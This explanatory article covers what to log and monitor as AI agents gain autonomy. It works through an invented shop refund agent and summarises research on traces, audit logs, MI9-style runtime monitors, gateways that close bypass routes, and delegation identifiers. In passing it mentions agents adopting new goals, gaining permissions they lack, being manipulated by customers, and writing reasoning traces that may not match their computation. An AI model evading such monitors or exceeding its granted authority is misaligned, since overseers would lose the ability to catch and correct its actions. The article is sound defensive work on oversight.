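# What to log and monitor in AI agents as their autonomy rises

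## What do observability and autonomy mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with a tool and reads the result. Unlike a conventional program, which follows steps a programmer wrote beforehand, an agent takes steps that depend on what the model produces while the program runs, so nobody can tell from the code what it will do in a given case. Observability is how well people can work out what happened inside a system from the data it produces. Autonomy is how far the system decides and acts without a human's approval or prompting. The more an agent does on its own, the more the people responsible for it depend on this data, because they did not see it act.

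### The agent's loop

In an invented but ordinary case, an online shop runs a refund agent with three tools, one each for reading orders, writing to customers and issuing refunds. A customer complains that her £40 kettle arrived broken. The program puts her message, the shop's refund policy and a description of the three tools into the model's input and calls the model. The model returns structured text that names the order-reading tool and gives an order number, 5102. The program runs that tool, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. The model then returns a request to refund £40, which the program passes to the refund tool. A third model call produces a message to the customer. A fourth produces no tool request, so the loop ends.

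The model only produces text, and the software around it, which engineers call the harness, turns that text into actions on the shop's systems. That makes the harness the obvious place to record an action or stop one. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) describe the same cycle as perceiving, retrieving, planning, acting and observing. They add that harnesses in production cap the number of steps, the cost and the running time, because an agent without such limits can repeat the cycle indefinitely.

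Steinder and Franke (2026) point out in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that nobody knows the loop's length, cost or route in advance. The shop could write down the correct sequence of steps for its checkout page and raise an alarm at any departure from it, but the refund agent has many correct sequences, and some of the wrong ones look just like them.

### Telemetry, observability, monitoring and the audit log

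Telemetry is the data a running system emits about itself. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops common tools for telemetry, divides this data into metrics, logs and traces, which are made up of spans.

| Term | Meaning | Instance from the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Numbers aggregated over a period | 212 refunds between nine and ten o'clock |
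| Log | A timestamped message from one component | "10:21:03, refund tool: refund accepted" |
| Span | The record of one step, with its name, its timing and further details | The refund call for order 5102: £40, 0.3 seconds, status OK |
| Trace | The linked record of one task, made up of spans | The four model calls and three tool calls that followed the kettle complaint |

A log line by itself usually lacks context. "Refund accepted" is of little help until a trace connects it to the complaint that led to the refund. In ordinary web services, the application's code largely determines what one component sends to another, but an agent's model generates that content afresh each time. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to run and maintain agents, therefore counts the inputs and outputs of every step as essential trace data.

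A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or an action ("the policy allows refunds for damaged goods, so..."). Despite the name, it is not a trace in the observability sense. It is another output of the model, and it may or may not match the computation that led to the answer or action.

The word "observability" comes from control theory, where the engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced it for linear dynamic systems. A system is observable in his sense if its outputs are enough to determine its internal state. Suppose a train's state consists of its position and speed. If the output is its position at every moment, the train is observable, because we can calculate its speed from the changes in position. If the output is only its speed, the train is not observable, because we can't work out its position without knowing where it started.

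Software engineers borrowed the idea without the mathematics. OpenTelemetry describes observability as being able to ask questions about a system from the outside, including questions that nobody foresaw. The practical test is whether developers can trace a fault without first adding more recording code. Suppose the shop wants to know which order the agent read before it paid a refund. If the span holds the order number, the shop can find out. If the agent emitted only "refund accepted", the shop can't tell, as with the train that reports its speed.

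Most operators also cannot fully observe the model that runs their agent. Wang and colleagues recommend recording the model's internal signals too, such as the scores it gives to each possible next word, but only an organisation that runs an openly available model on its own machines has full access to them. A shop that rents its model from a provider mostly sees inputs and outputs. It can establish that the agent read order 5120 instead of 5102, but not necessarily why.

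Monitoring means examining telemetry, live or afterwards, to notice problems and respond to them. Observability is a property of the system, and a team can have one without the other. It may store complete traces that nobody opens, or watch a dashboard all day that shows only the number of refunds per hour. An audit log is a protected record that lets people outside the engineering team establish later who did what and with what authority. Engineers can discard some ordinary traces to save storage and delete the rest after a few weeks without much harm, but an audit log loses most of its value if it has gaps or if the people under scrutiny could have edited it.

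### Autonomy and agency

Agency is the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow, whether or not a human approves each one. It is distinct from autonomy, though many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

If the shop builds an agent with thirty tools that can cancel orders, change addresses and pay suppliers, but requires a clerk to approve every call, the agent has high agency and low autonomy. An agent with one tool, which looks up the delivery status of parcels, has low agency but high autonomy if the shop leaves it running all night with nobody approving its calls. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives a similar example of an agent that can only call a calculator but does so continuously in the background, unsupervised. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make independently of the model's capability.

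The two agents need different records. For the thirty-tool agent, it is important to record the approvals: what the clerk saw, what the clerk decided, and whether the action that followed was the one shown on the screen. The parcel agent has no approvals to record, and its worst likely outcomes are wrong information, a large bill or a leak of customers' data. The risk of a leak is a reason to follow Safin and Balta (2026), who in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* count both the information an agent can reach and the things it can change as part of its agency.

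The refund agent is somewhere in between. The shop can raise its autonomy without changing its tools by dropping the rule that a clerk must approve refunds under £50. It can also raise the agent's agency without changing its autonomy by adding a fourth tool under the existing approval rule. Neither change makes a payment easier to reverse. Safin and Balta treat the need for human approval as part of the autonomy design, and reversibility as a property of the action itself.

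They also argue that the two dimensions constrain each other in practice. When fewer people can catch an agent's errors, it stays reliable only if its actions are limited to what the model can handle alone. This is plausible, but they offer it as a qualitative sketch, not a measurement. AWS's framework, *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, draws the same distinction and ties each dimension to its own controls, with permissions and boundaries for agency and oversight for autonomy. Its four categories raise agency and autonomy together, from none to full, so the overnight parcel agent, which starts by itself but changes nothing, fits none of them well.

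Agency is useful when planning what to monitor because the shop can write it down. An agent's declared capabilities are a machine-readable statement of the tools, permissions and limits it is supposed to have. Autonomy is harder to pin down because it can vary by tool and by the amount of money involved, although several groups have proposed numbered levels for it. Delegation, the passing of authority from a person to an agent or from one agent to another, connects agency and autonomy. When the shop's manager lets the agent refund up to £50 without asking, she gives it a new permission and also stops approving those refunds herself.

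### Three uses of a record

A developer who wants to repair a fault has to find the step where the task went wrong, so she wants the full input and output of every model call and tool call. She can usually wait until the next morning for this data, and if the fault is common, a sample of tasks is enough.

Stopping harm in progress takes far less data but far more speed. Before the refund goes out, a check needs perhaps three facts: who complained, whose order it is, and how much the agent wants to pay. A synchronous check must finish before the action proceeds. An asynchronous check runs while the agent continues or after it has finished, so how much harm it can prevent depends on the detection delay, the time between a harmful action and when a person or system detects it. If a faulty agent issues a bad refund every twenty seconds and a reviewer notices after an hour, the shop has already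 paid 180 of them.

Someone may need to establish responsibility months later, when a customer disputes a payment or an auditor asks about one. Speed hardly matters by then, but the records need to be complete because a sample could leave out the disputed refund. They also need to show what authority the agent had, including who set the £50 limit, whether a clerk approved the refund, and which version of the policy applied that day. A developer looking for a fault may not need any of this evidence.

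An experiment by Wang and colleagues found that interrupting an agent during a run made it safer, while repairing the results afterwards did not. They built 32 small tasks, including order processing, and ran each three times. In 72 of the 96 runs they planted a fault, for instance by making the agent select the wrong order or skip the policy check. They scored separately whether the final state was correct and whether the agent had avoided unsafe operations. Every order update left a permanent entry, so an agent could correct a wrong update but not erase it. Without intervention, 25% of runs ended in the correct state and 50% were safe. When a repair step started after a failed run, 99% ended correctly, but the share of safe runs stayed at 50%. That share rose, to 87.5%, only when a detector watched the run and interrupted it. In the runs that still failed, the agent had done something irreversible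 before the next check.

The exact percentages would not carry over to a real shop, because the researchers planted the faults themselves and their detector caught all 72 without a false alarm, which is unlikely with live traffic. The gap between 99% and 50% depends less on these details. It arises because some actions cannot be undone, and a refund to a stranger's card is often one of them.

### Why healthy services can hide a wrong refund

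Companies already monitor their web services, mostly for errors and delays. A web service answers each request with a status code, and 200 means that it handled the request normally. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems built on language models, notes that current tools count a request as a success if it returns 200 within an acceptable time, whatever the content. A shop that used only these tools to monitor its agent could therefore miss a wrong answer.

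Suppose the refund agent's model writes order number 5120 instead of 5102. Order 5120 is another customer's £60 toaster. The order reader finds it and returns 200. The refund tool checks that the order is paid and the amount matches, sends £60 to the wrong person and returns 200. The first customer receives a polite message saying her refund is on its way. The error rate doesn't change, response times are normal, and the trace has the same shape as one for a correct refund. The message isn't evidence that the refund was correct either, because the model that got the order number wrong also wrote the message.

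Wang and colleagues give two cases of the same kind. In one, an agent for medical appointments cancels the existing appointment before confirming a new one, then finds no free slot, although every tool call succeeds. In the other, an agent for expense claims classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and pays for it, yet every span in the trace completes successfully. They also print a sample log of a refund that fails, without losing anyone money, because a required field is missing. The log shows status code 400 and an error line, so ordinary monitoring catches the failure.

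Tools made for language models record prompts, responses and tool calls, but according to *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026), someone still has to read those logs one by one to find a decline in decision quality. That is too pessimistic for the toaster case, where a one-line rule requiring the person who complained to be the person who placed the order would have stopped the payment, provided the harness had both identities. The sightseeing tour is harder to catch because no two fields in the record contradict each other, so a check has to interpret the text.

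*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the fullest account of such failures in daily use. Wu ran a personal-assistant agent with 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, and over eight weeks he documented 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automated indicator stayed green. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and roughly 70% were discovered because a person read the agent's output and found something odd. In one incident, an error page got into the model's input, and the model wrote a confident report on a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. The 70% figure comes from one system with one human operator, and Wu only counted incidents that the automatic checks had missed at first, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such checks work. It does show that in this system a person usually noticed the failures the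 checks had missed. A shop whose agent refunds the wrong people should therefore expect to learn of the error from a customer.

A follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), tried to automate part of that reading with an observer. During development, the observer itself failed silently ten times. In one failure it contaminated its own evidence file, and twice it confidently reported a fault in a mechanism that was working.

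## What should be recorded when an agent acts?

Suppose a customer complains about a broken kettle, and a shop's agent refunds a toaster instead. When she writes again to ask where her money is, staff can find the mistake in a minute if the system stored her complaint, the order number the model wrote and the card that received the money. An action record is the set of fields a system stores about one action.

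### One refund, field by field

Suppose the agent handles the kettle complaint correctly this time, and the shop still requires a clerk to approve every refund. The harness could build this record as the refund goes through. The names and numbers are made up.

| Field | Entry for the kettle refund | What someone can find out from it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | refund-agent 3.2 | Which code, instructions and tool descriptions the agent had |
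| Model | Requested "model-x", answered by "model-x-0915" | Whether the provider had changed the model |
| User and task | Customer 881, complaint 7731 | For whom the agent was working, and on what |
| Time and sequence number | 10:21:02, action 2 | What had already happened |
| Inputs | Complaint text, order 5102 as of 10:21:00, refund policy 14 | What information the model had |
| Proposed action | Refund order 5102, £40 | What the model asked for |
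| Policy decision | Hold, reason "refund needs clerk", rule set 9 | Whether the rules permitted it, and which rule applied |
| Approval | Clerk 12 at 10:22:40, with a copy of the approval screen | Who agreed, and on what information |
| Result | Refund tool: accepted, 10:22:41 | Whether the tool reported success |
| Outside change | Payment provider's refund R-903, £40 to the card used for order 5102 | Whether the money moved, and where |

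The agent's version number has to cover its instructions and tool descriptions as well as its code. Changing one sentence in the instructions, or in the description of the refund tool, may change how the model behaves. The record needs two entries for the model, the name the shop requested and the dated version the provider used, because a shop often requests a general name and the provider decides which version to run.

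Timestamps don't reliably show the order of events. Steps can be a fraction of a second apart, and two machines' clocks can differ by more than that, so a refund can appear to precede the order lookup that led to it. A sequence number that goes up by one with every action shows the correct order. It also helps detect harm that builds up gradually. In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, a proposal for software that would manage agents much as an operating system manages programs, Sharma and Shah (2026) warn that actions can be harmful together even if the rules permit each one. If a customer gets five £45 refunds on the same order, for example, each refund is within a £50 limit. The shop can see the pattern only if the five records share an order number and a person or automated rule checks them as a series.

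The shop can log the agent's inputs as copies or as references. References take less space and keep customers' letters out of the log, but the data they point to can change. If the record only points to order 5102 and the warehouse later marks that order as returned, an investigator will see a status the agent never saw. Each reference therefore needs a version or a time, and the order system has to keep old versions of each order. Sharma and Shah recommend a short summary of the inputs plus references to the details.

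The record should list the proposed action and the final one separately because they can differ. The clerk might cut the refund to £30 because the customer is keeping some of the parts. If the record listed only the £30, nobody could tell whether the model or the clerk had chosen that amount.

The log should also include proposed actions that were blocked. When a rule blocks an agent's proposed £400 refund, nothing changes in the payment system, so a log of completed payments won't show the attempt. Twelve such proposals in an hour would be a good reason to check whether a customer is manipulating the agent. When a clerk approves an action, the log should include what the clerk saw as well as the clerk's name. If the screen showed "£40, damaged goods" without an order number, the clerk could not have caught a mix-up between orders, and the shop should fix the screen before blaming anyone.

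The last two rows are both needed when a request times out. Suppose the refund tool sends a request to pay £40, waits thirty seconds for an answer and gives up. The payment may still have gone through. If it did, and the agent sees the timeout and retries successfully, the tool's results will suggest one refund when the payment provider has made two. The shop will find the extra payment only if it also collects the provider's reference numbers.

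### What OpenTelemetry's conventions cover

Different companies often write the software that emits telemetry and the software that displays it, so they need common names for the data. A semantic convention is an agreed list of these names and their meanings. OpenTelemetry maintains one for generative AI, and model providers have started to support OpenTelemetry's trace format. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic began a public beta in October 2026 that lets developers export traces from its Claude platform to the observability tools they already use.

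OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines an `invoke_agent` span that covers the agent's run. Each model call has its own span, with the operation name `chat` for a conversational model, and each tool call has an `execute_tool` span. The kettle refund would produce eight spans: one for the run, four for model calls and three for tool calls. Other span types cover creating an agent on a remote service and searching a collection of documents.

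Every span carries named details called attributes, and OpenTelemetry gives each one a requirement level. The main attributes for the `invoke_agent` span are as follows.

| Requirement level | Main attributes |
|---|---|
| Required | Name of the operation, name of the model provider |
| Required under a condition, mostly that the information exists | Agent's ID, name and version; conversation ID; requested model; type of error |
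| Recommended | Settings such as temperature, the reason the model stopped, number of input and output tokens |
| Opt-in | Input messages, output messages, system instructions, tool definitions |

(A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which models read and write text.)

With the opt-in attributes switched off, the agent span would show that refund-agent 3.2 ran without an error, which model it requested and how many tokens it used. It would look the same for the correct refund and the toaster refund. The order number could appear in the tool spans, because the conventions have covered details of tool calls since version 1.38, according to the database company Greptime (2026). The shop should check before launch that its software records those details.

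The messages are opt-in because, OpenTelemetry warns, they are likely to contain personal data. A customer may put her bank details in a complaint, for example. OpenTelemetry also advises against storing tool definitions by default because they can be large. For document searches, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes the query and the list of retrieved documents opt-in. Each document in that list should have at least an ID and a relevance score, so the shop may learn that the agent consulted the refund policy but not what the policy said that day.

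Some attributes outside the opt-in group also need careful reading. Many platforms accept OpenAI-format requests, so a recording library may enter `openai` as the provider when another company's model answered. OpenTelemetry suggests also checking the model names and the server address. The model needs two entries because the model requested can differ from the one that responded, as in OpenTelemetry's example values of `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613`. OpenTelemetry later split `invoke_agent` into one span type for agents on a remote service and another for agents inside the caller's own program. The remote type no longer lists the responding model, so a company that rents a whole agent can't rely on this span to identify the model version it got.

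These names may still change. OpenTelemetry gives the conventions the status "Development", and Greptime's list shows changes to them in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. Boyu Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved this work to its own repository in June 2026 and had published no official release there by 21 August. In *Day 29｜展望*, a practitioner's article of 8 October, Fngi (2026) still describes the conventions as unstable. The new repository holds the current text, but its front page has the word "TODO" in place of a schema address, which would let programs look up the version of the names in a given record. Until that address exists, the shop should store the version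 itself.

OpenTelemetry asks developers of recording software built for version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old names by default and offer the new ones through a setting. Two parts of the shop's system can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry and use different names for the same thing. If a dashboard filters on `gen_ai.provider.name`, it omits every span from the older part and shows no error. Fngi warns of such gaps and advises teams to convert all names to one form when they export the data, and to check regularly that the dashboard covers as much of the data as they expect.

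Adding this recording code to an agent framework takes engineers a lot of time. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (12 November 2026) describes a trial in which a team of agents does much of the work. The agents inspect a framework, propose a plan, write the code and check the resulting telemetry with a tool named Weaver. Engineers review the plan and the code. Weaver's check can confirm that a span has the right fields, but not that the order number in one of them matches the order the customer complained about.

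### Permission, refusal and approval

TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader*, an article on a vendor's site, criticises the conventions for identifying the software that ran but not who authorised it or within what limits, which an auditor needs to know. None of the `invoke_agent` span's attributes holds a policy decision or a person's approval, which supports this criticism. An operator can add such fields under its own names, but other companies' tools won't recognise them.

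Sharma and Shah put permission at the centre. Their minimum record for an action contains:

- identifiers for the agent and for the tenant, meaning the customer or department it works for
- timestamps and sequence numbers
- an identifier for the goal or task
- a summary of the inputs, with references to the full versions
- the parameters of the proposed action
- reason codes for the policy decision
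- details of the tool call, including the restrictions under which the tool ran
- a summary of the output, with a check on its integrity
- links to the operating system's own traces

This list covers most of the refund record, but it has no entry for the model's version, for an approval or for the change in an outside system. Sharma and Shah do want approvals for high-impact operations, and they want every action attributed to both the agent and the person who delegated it. The shop would have to add the missing entries. Without the model's version, it couldn't tell whether a run of bad refunds began when the provider updated the model.

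The links to the operating system's traces let the shop check the agent's log against an independent record. For example, the agent's log might show a single call to the refund tool, while the traces might show that the tool's process also opened a connection to an unknown server. Operating systems don't match the two records by themselves, so the harness has to pass the tool an identifier for the action.

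Sharma and Shah also require an explicit "allow" before any action with outside effects, and the system must store every decision to allow, deny or defer before it gives the agent its next turn. It would be safer for a shop to follow a stricter rule and store the decision before the refund tool runs. Otherwise, the harness could crash after paying out £40 but before writing its only entry, leaving no record of the payment. If the decision were already stored, the same crash would leave a decision without a result, which someone could investigate.

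A log is complete only if every action passes through the software that writes it. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a product, in public preview, that sits between agents and the models and tools they use. It logs each tool call that passes through, with the identity that made the call and a status such as "completed", "error" or "denied by policy". The agent's developers only have to direct its traffic to the gateway. A call that bypasses the gateway isn't logged, which is why Sharma and Shah want network and operating-system controls that block other routes. The shop could store the password for its payment system only in the gateway, so that the agent can't issue a refund any other way.

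### MI9's three classes of events

An agent can also go wrong before it acts, for instance by adopting a new goal. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) argue that most violations begin with steps like this and that ordinary telemetry misses them. *MI9*, their framework for controlling agents while they run, sorts what an agent does into three classes of events.

Cognitive events are changes in the agent's reasoning or internal state, such as setting a goal, starting a plan or reading from memory. Action events are operations on the outside world, such as tool calls and requests for authorisation. Coordination events involve other agents or people, and include sending a message, starting a subordinate agent and referring a case to a human. In the kettle case, looking up the customer's earlier complaints in the agent's memory would be a cognitive event, the refund call an action event, and the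 request to the clerk a coordination event. Every event record also includes the agent's identity, its risk tier and the policy that applies.

| Part of the refund | OpenTelemetry | Sharma and Shah | *MI9* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model read | Full messages, opt-in | Summary with references | `memory.read` for stored information |
| Refund call | `execute_tool` span | Proposed parameters, details of the tool call | `tool.invoke` |
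| Policy decision | No attribute on the agent span | Reason codes | `auth.request`, policy context on every event |
| Clerk's approval | No attribute on the agent span | Not in the minimum list | `human.escalate`, `approve.action` |
| Change of goal | No attribute on the agent span | Goal or task identifier | `goal.set` |

Because the events have fixed types, a program can check their order. In one of the paper's examples, a monitor detects a tool call that transfers money, enters a "pending approval" state, and reports a violation if a manager's approval doesn't follow within 60 seconds. Unless the harness holds the payment during that time, the report comes after the money has been sent. Recording the proposal and the execution as separate entries avoids this, because the monitor can start the 60-second count at the proposal.

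Wang, Singhal and colleagues also claim that if events reach the monitor too late, it may miss violations but will never raise a false alarm. That looks wrong for their own 60-second approval rule. If a manager approves after 20 seconds but a network fault delays the approval event by two minutes, the monitor will have received no approval when the 60 seconds are up, so it will raise a false alarm.

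The evaluation of MI9 used 1,033 synthetic scenarios generated by the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the logs that each monitoring system would have produced, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged the logs and calculated the scores. The evaluation compared MI9 with OpenTelemetry and with the commercial tracing tool LangSmith, each combined with Open Policy Agent, a program that checks actions against written rules.

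| Measure | MI9 | OpenTelemetry with policy rules | LangSmith with policy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 99.81% | 93.98% | 68.52% |
| Detections with a complete chain from reasoning to outcome | 0.822 | 0.448 | 0.348 |
| Violations with an early warning | 0.672 | 0.341 | 0.107 |
| Attempted violations stopped | 0.578 | 0.116 | 0.020 |

The researchers call the comparison like for like because all three systems faced the same scenarios, but the systems didn't receive the same events or tuning. The researchers withheld the cognitive signals from the OpenTelemetry baseline, and both the cognitive and the coordination events from LangSmith. They also tuned MI9's settings and left the baselines on their public defaults. Part of MI9's lead follows from this set-up, because a rule that reacts to a change of goal can't work on a log that doesn't record goals. The comparison doesn't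 show how much of the lead comes from each of the events, MI9's rules and the tuning. Separating them would require giving the baselines the full set of events, or running MI9 without the cognitive ones.

The chain measure favours MI9 by definition, because a detection only counts if the log includes the agent's reasoning. The baselines still scored 0.448 and 0.348 on it, which is odd. Perhaps the model that wrote the logs filled in some reasoning, or the judge was lenient.

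A baseline without cognitive events still detected 93.98% of violations, so most violations must have left signs in the agent's actions, even if most began with cognitive events, as claimed. This is encouraging for organizations that can record only actions, to the extent that simulated logs can be trusted.

The paper's "false positive rate" is the share of alarms that were false. The shop would want the share of legitimate refunds that set off an alarm, which is what the term usually means, but it can't work that out from the published figure. The mix of scenarios is also a problem. Only nine are labeled as privilege escalation, in which an agent gains permissions it shouldn't have, though this is one of the four risks MI9 is meant to address. Another 148 concern model inversion, an attempt to extract a model's training data.

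Wang, Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that their results need confirmation on live systems. Until then, the evaluation supports the modest point that rules can only use recorded events. It gives no reason to expect a 99.81% detection rate in a shop, where real software would write the logs and sometimes leave things out. Even in the simulation, MI9 stopped only 58% of the attempted violations, and stopping a violation matters more than detecting it when the action is a payment.

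### What a replay can reproduce

Programmers often investigate a fault by running the program again on the same input. With an agent, some parts of the run will repeat exactly and others won't.

A policy check written in ordinary code can reproduce its decision exactly. Sharma and Shah want the system to store everything that influenced the decision, including the policy version and any classifier output. Suppose the shop holds every refund that a fraud-detection model scores above 0.8. After an update, the model may give 0.79 to a refund that scored 0.81 last week. If the shop stored the original score and the version of the rule, it will get the original decision whenever it repeats the check.

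The same records let the shop test a new rule on old cases. For example, it could apply a £30 limit to last month's refunds and count how many a clerk would have had to approve. This works only up to the first changed decision in each task, because after that the agent would have received a different reply from the harness and might have acted differently.

The shop can also rebuild the context, the complete text that went into a model call, if it stored the inputs or kept their old versions. When the harness shortens a long conversation, the record has to include the original messages and the version of the software that summarised them. OpenTelemetry allows recording software to cut messages short, but nobody can rebuild the whole context from a shortened copy. A full context can settle a case quickly. If the harness had dropped the customer's first message, including the order number,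 to save space, the investigator would see that the number 5102 was missing from the model's input. A rebuilt context shows what the agent could have known, as Sharma and Shah put it, but it doesn't show which parts affected the output.

An investigator needs the stored output to know what the model wrote, because repeating the call may not reproduce it. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software usually picks one at random. Some providers accept a seed, a number that fixes the starting point of the random choices, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result. If the model writes 5120 instead of 5102 in 2% of cases, an investigator who repeats the call 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing the error (0.98 to the power of 50). If she does see it, she learns that the error is possible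 and roughly how common it is, but not whether the model made it in the original call.

Rerunning the whole task can also repeat its real actions. To avoid paying another £40, the investigator gives the agent the stored tool results rather than live access to the tools. That works as long as the model makes the same calls. If it looks up order 5102 this time instead of 5120, there is no stored result to return.

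Some providers also hide the model's reasoning trace or return only a summary of it. The shop then has the request, the tool call, the timing and perhaps the number of reasoning tokens, which the conventions have covered since version 1.41. From a count of 900 tokens, the shop can tell that the model generated a long text before requesting the refund, but not whether it detected that the order numbers differed or whether a threat in the complaint influenced it. A visible reasoning trace might settle these questions, though it may not match the computation behind the answer.

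When a model's reasoning is hidden, some of MI9's cognitive events become harder to log than others. The harness carries out memory reads, so it can log them regardless of what the provider does. It can log a change of goal only if the agent's software stores the goal explicitly or the model writes it down where the shop can read it. Wang, Singhal and colleagues say that some agent frameworks let other software observe each step, while thin wrappers around a provider's interface mostly expose action events. A shop with such a wrapper would be closer to the baselines in their comparison than to MI9. It would still see every proposed refund, because the harness has to read each proposal before acting on it. A rule that compares the order in the complaint with the order in the proposal therefore needs no reasoning trace.

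## How can the record be trusted, and the authority behind an action traced?

Suppose the shop's refund agent reads the complaint about the kettle, decides the customer should get £40 back, and starts a second agent to handle the payment. The payment agent issues the refund through a service account, a login that belongs to software instead of a person. The warehouse's returns agent uses the same account. Three months later, an auditor asks who authorised the payment and how she can be sure nobody has changed the records.

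### Which logs name the right actor

| Log | Entry | Actor named |
|---|---|---|
| Payment provider | Refund R-903, £40, account `shop-payments` | A shared account |
| Payment agent's trace | Refund tool called for order 5102, £40 | The payment agent, but not who started it |
| Refund agent's trace | Payment agent started, reply "refund done" | The refund agent, with no refund call |
| Complaints system | Complaint 7731 closed | The refund agent |

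Every entry is accurate, but none names the manager who allowed refunds under £50 without a clerk's approval. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes the same gap in a log that records Agent B's call to an outside service but not that Agent A started the task. The paper proposes measuring the share of actions whose whole chain an investigator can recover and the average number of links recovered.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for building governance rules into agent systems, requires a coordinating agent's trace to include the worker agent's identity and authority as well as its output. If the trace records only a payment agent's reply of "refund done", an investigator can't tell whether that agent followed an instruction or chose the amount itself.

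Few organisations seem able to trace all their agents' actions to a human sponsor. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Strata, in which 28% of organisations could do so across all their environments. Some of the other 72% can probably trace part of what their agents do.

A simple remedy in the kettle case is for the refund agent to pass its trace identifier to the payment agent, so that the spans of both agents join one trace. But the link breaks if the request goes through a queue or an outside vendor that drops the identifier, and even an unbroken trace doesn't show the authority behind each action. If a customer complains about two orders at once, the agent might refund £40 under the manager's standing permission and £80 under a clerk's approval, all in one trace. The manager's permission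 also covers actions in hundreds of other traces.

### Can anyone reconstruct a delegation afterwards?

Mishra and Sharad (2026) argue in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that existing logs and traces can't in general show which actions belonged to which delegation. Both work at Splunk, which sells log analysis software. They set four requirements and judge how far current records meet them.

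| Requirement | Audit logs | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Every event has a lasting delegation identifier | No | Partly: a trace can carry one, but no standard defines it |
| The record keeps authority separate from cause and effect | No | No |
| The record links each delegation to the one it came from | No | No |
| All tools use the same names for actions and resources | Partly | Partly |

The proof uses a case where two delegations to the same agent are active at the same time. Suppose the support manager and the warehouse manager have both authorised the payment agent, and the log contains six refunds. If each manager authorised at least one, there are 62 ways to divide the refunds between them (2 to the power of 6, minus 2). The log would be the same in all 62 cases, so nobody can tell from it which manager authorised which refund.

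The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its main assumption, that no recorded detail of an event reveals the delegation. Many real logs do contain such details. If each manager's delegation had its own payment account, the account name would identify the delegation. The complaint number would too, if every complaint had exactly one delegation behind it.

The proof also treats every division as possible, although permissions and times rule some out. If the support manager's limit is £50, an £80 refund must have been made under the warehouse manager's authority or under none. The risk of ambiguity therefore depends on the system, and the shop can't use the proof to estimate its own risk.

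Mishra and Sharad's remedy is to record the delegation when the action happens. A gateway between the agents and their tools creates a `delegation_id`, ties it to the person who logged in, and adds it to every event. When the refund agent starts the payment agent, the second agent either keeps the same identifier or gets a new one, and the gateway stores the old one as `delegation_parent_id`. The parent field is optional in their schema, so an organization that gives each new agent a new identifier has to make the field compulsory, or the chain breaks again. The gateway treats labels supplied by the agent as unconfirmed hints, and marks an event as "unbound" if the delegation is missing, so that an investigator can distinguish lost data from an action nobody delegated.

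Mishra and Sharad tested the delegation identifier on simulated traffic from 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, comparing it with three ways of guessing which events belong together: by trace, by time window, and by a mixture of the two. When a task ran in parallel across several tools, a typical delegation fell into 35 unconnected pieces, and grouping by trace recovered a median of 6% of its events. In tasks with many retries, the figures were 55 pieces and 4%. The delegation identifier correctly grouped every event that passed through the gateway, but as Mishra and Sharad acknowledge, this was almost guaranteed because the same gateway assigned the identifiers and supplied the correct groupings used to score the test.

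The rest of the comparison is hard to use. Grouping by time window recovered all of a typical delegation's events, but the measure doesn't penalize including unrelated events, so a method that put every event in one group would score 100%. The paper's text and results table are also inconsistent about which method left 10,856 possible groupings in the multi-agent workflow. That workflow is the closest to the shop's two agents, but every delegation in it produced one connected trace, so the simulation didn't test what happens when the trace breaks between agents.

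The identifiers cost little. In a small trial with real tool calls, they increased the average event from 341 to 588 bytes.

A recorded chain can also help stop violations. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) describes an order agent that sends a European customer's data to a shipping agent, which forwards it to an analytics agent in the United States. A check at each agent's boundary passes both transfers, because the first stays in Europe and the data's origin is no longer visible in the second. The paper's system, which follows the whole chain, prevented 98.3% of planted violations, compared with 78.8% for boundary checks without access to the chain. The two systems also differed in other ways, so the chain may not account for the whole gap.

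### Identifiers for agents and proof of approval

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs to help outsiders learn where agents are used and who uses them. An agent could attach its identifier to a request, much as a browser adds a header, and a bank could refuse requests that lacked an identifier. The identifier could point to an "agent card" listing the agent's user, its developer, its permissions and whether a person or another agent had started it. Chan and colleagues also warned that nobody had a reliable way to detect when one agent had created another. They presented these measures as options for further study, partly because information about an agent is often also information about its user.

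The auditor couldn't tell from the agent identifier alone which manager the payment agent was working for, because the identifier is the same for every manager. She also needs a record of the delegation.

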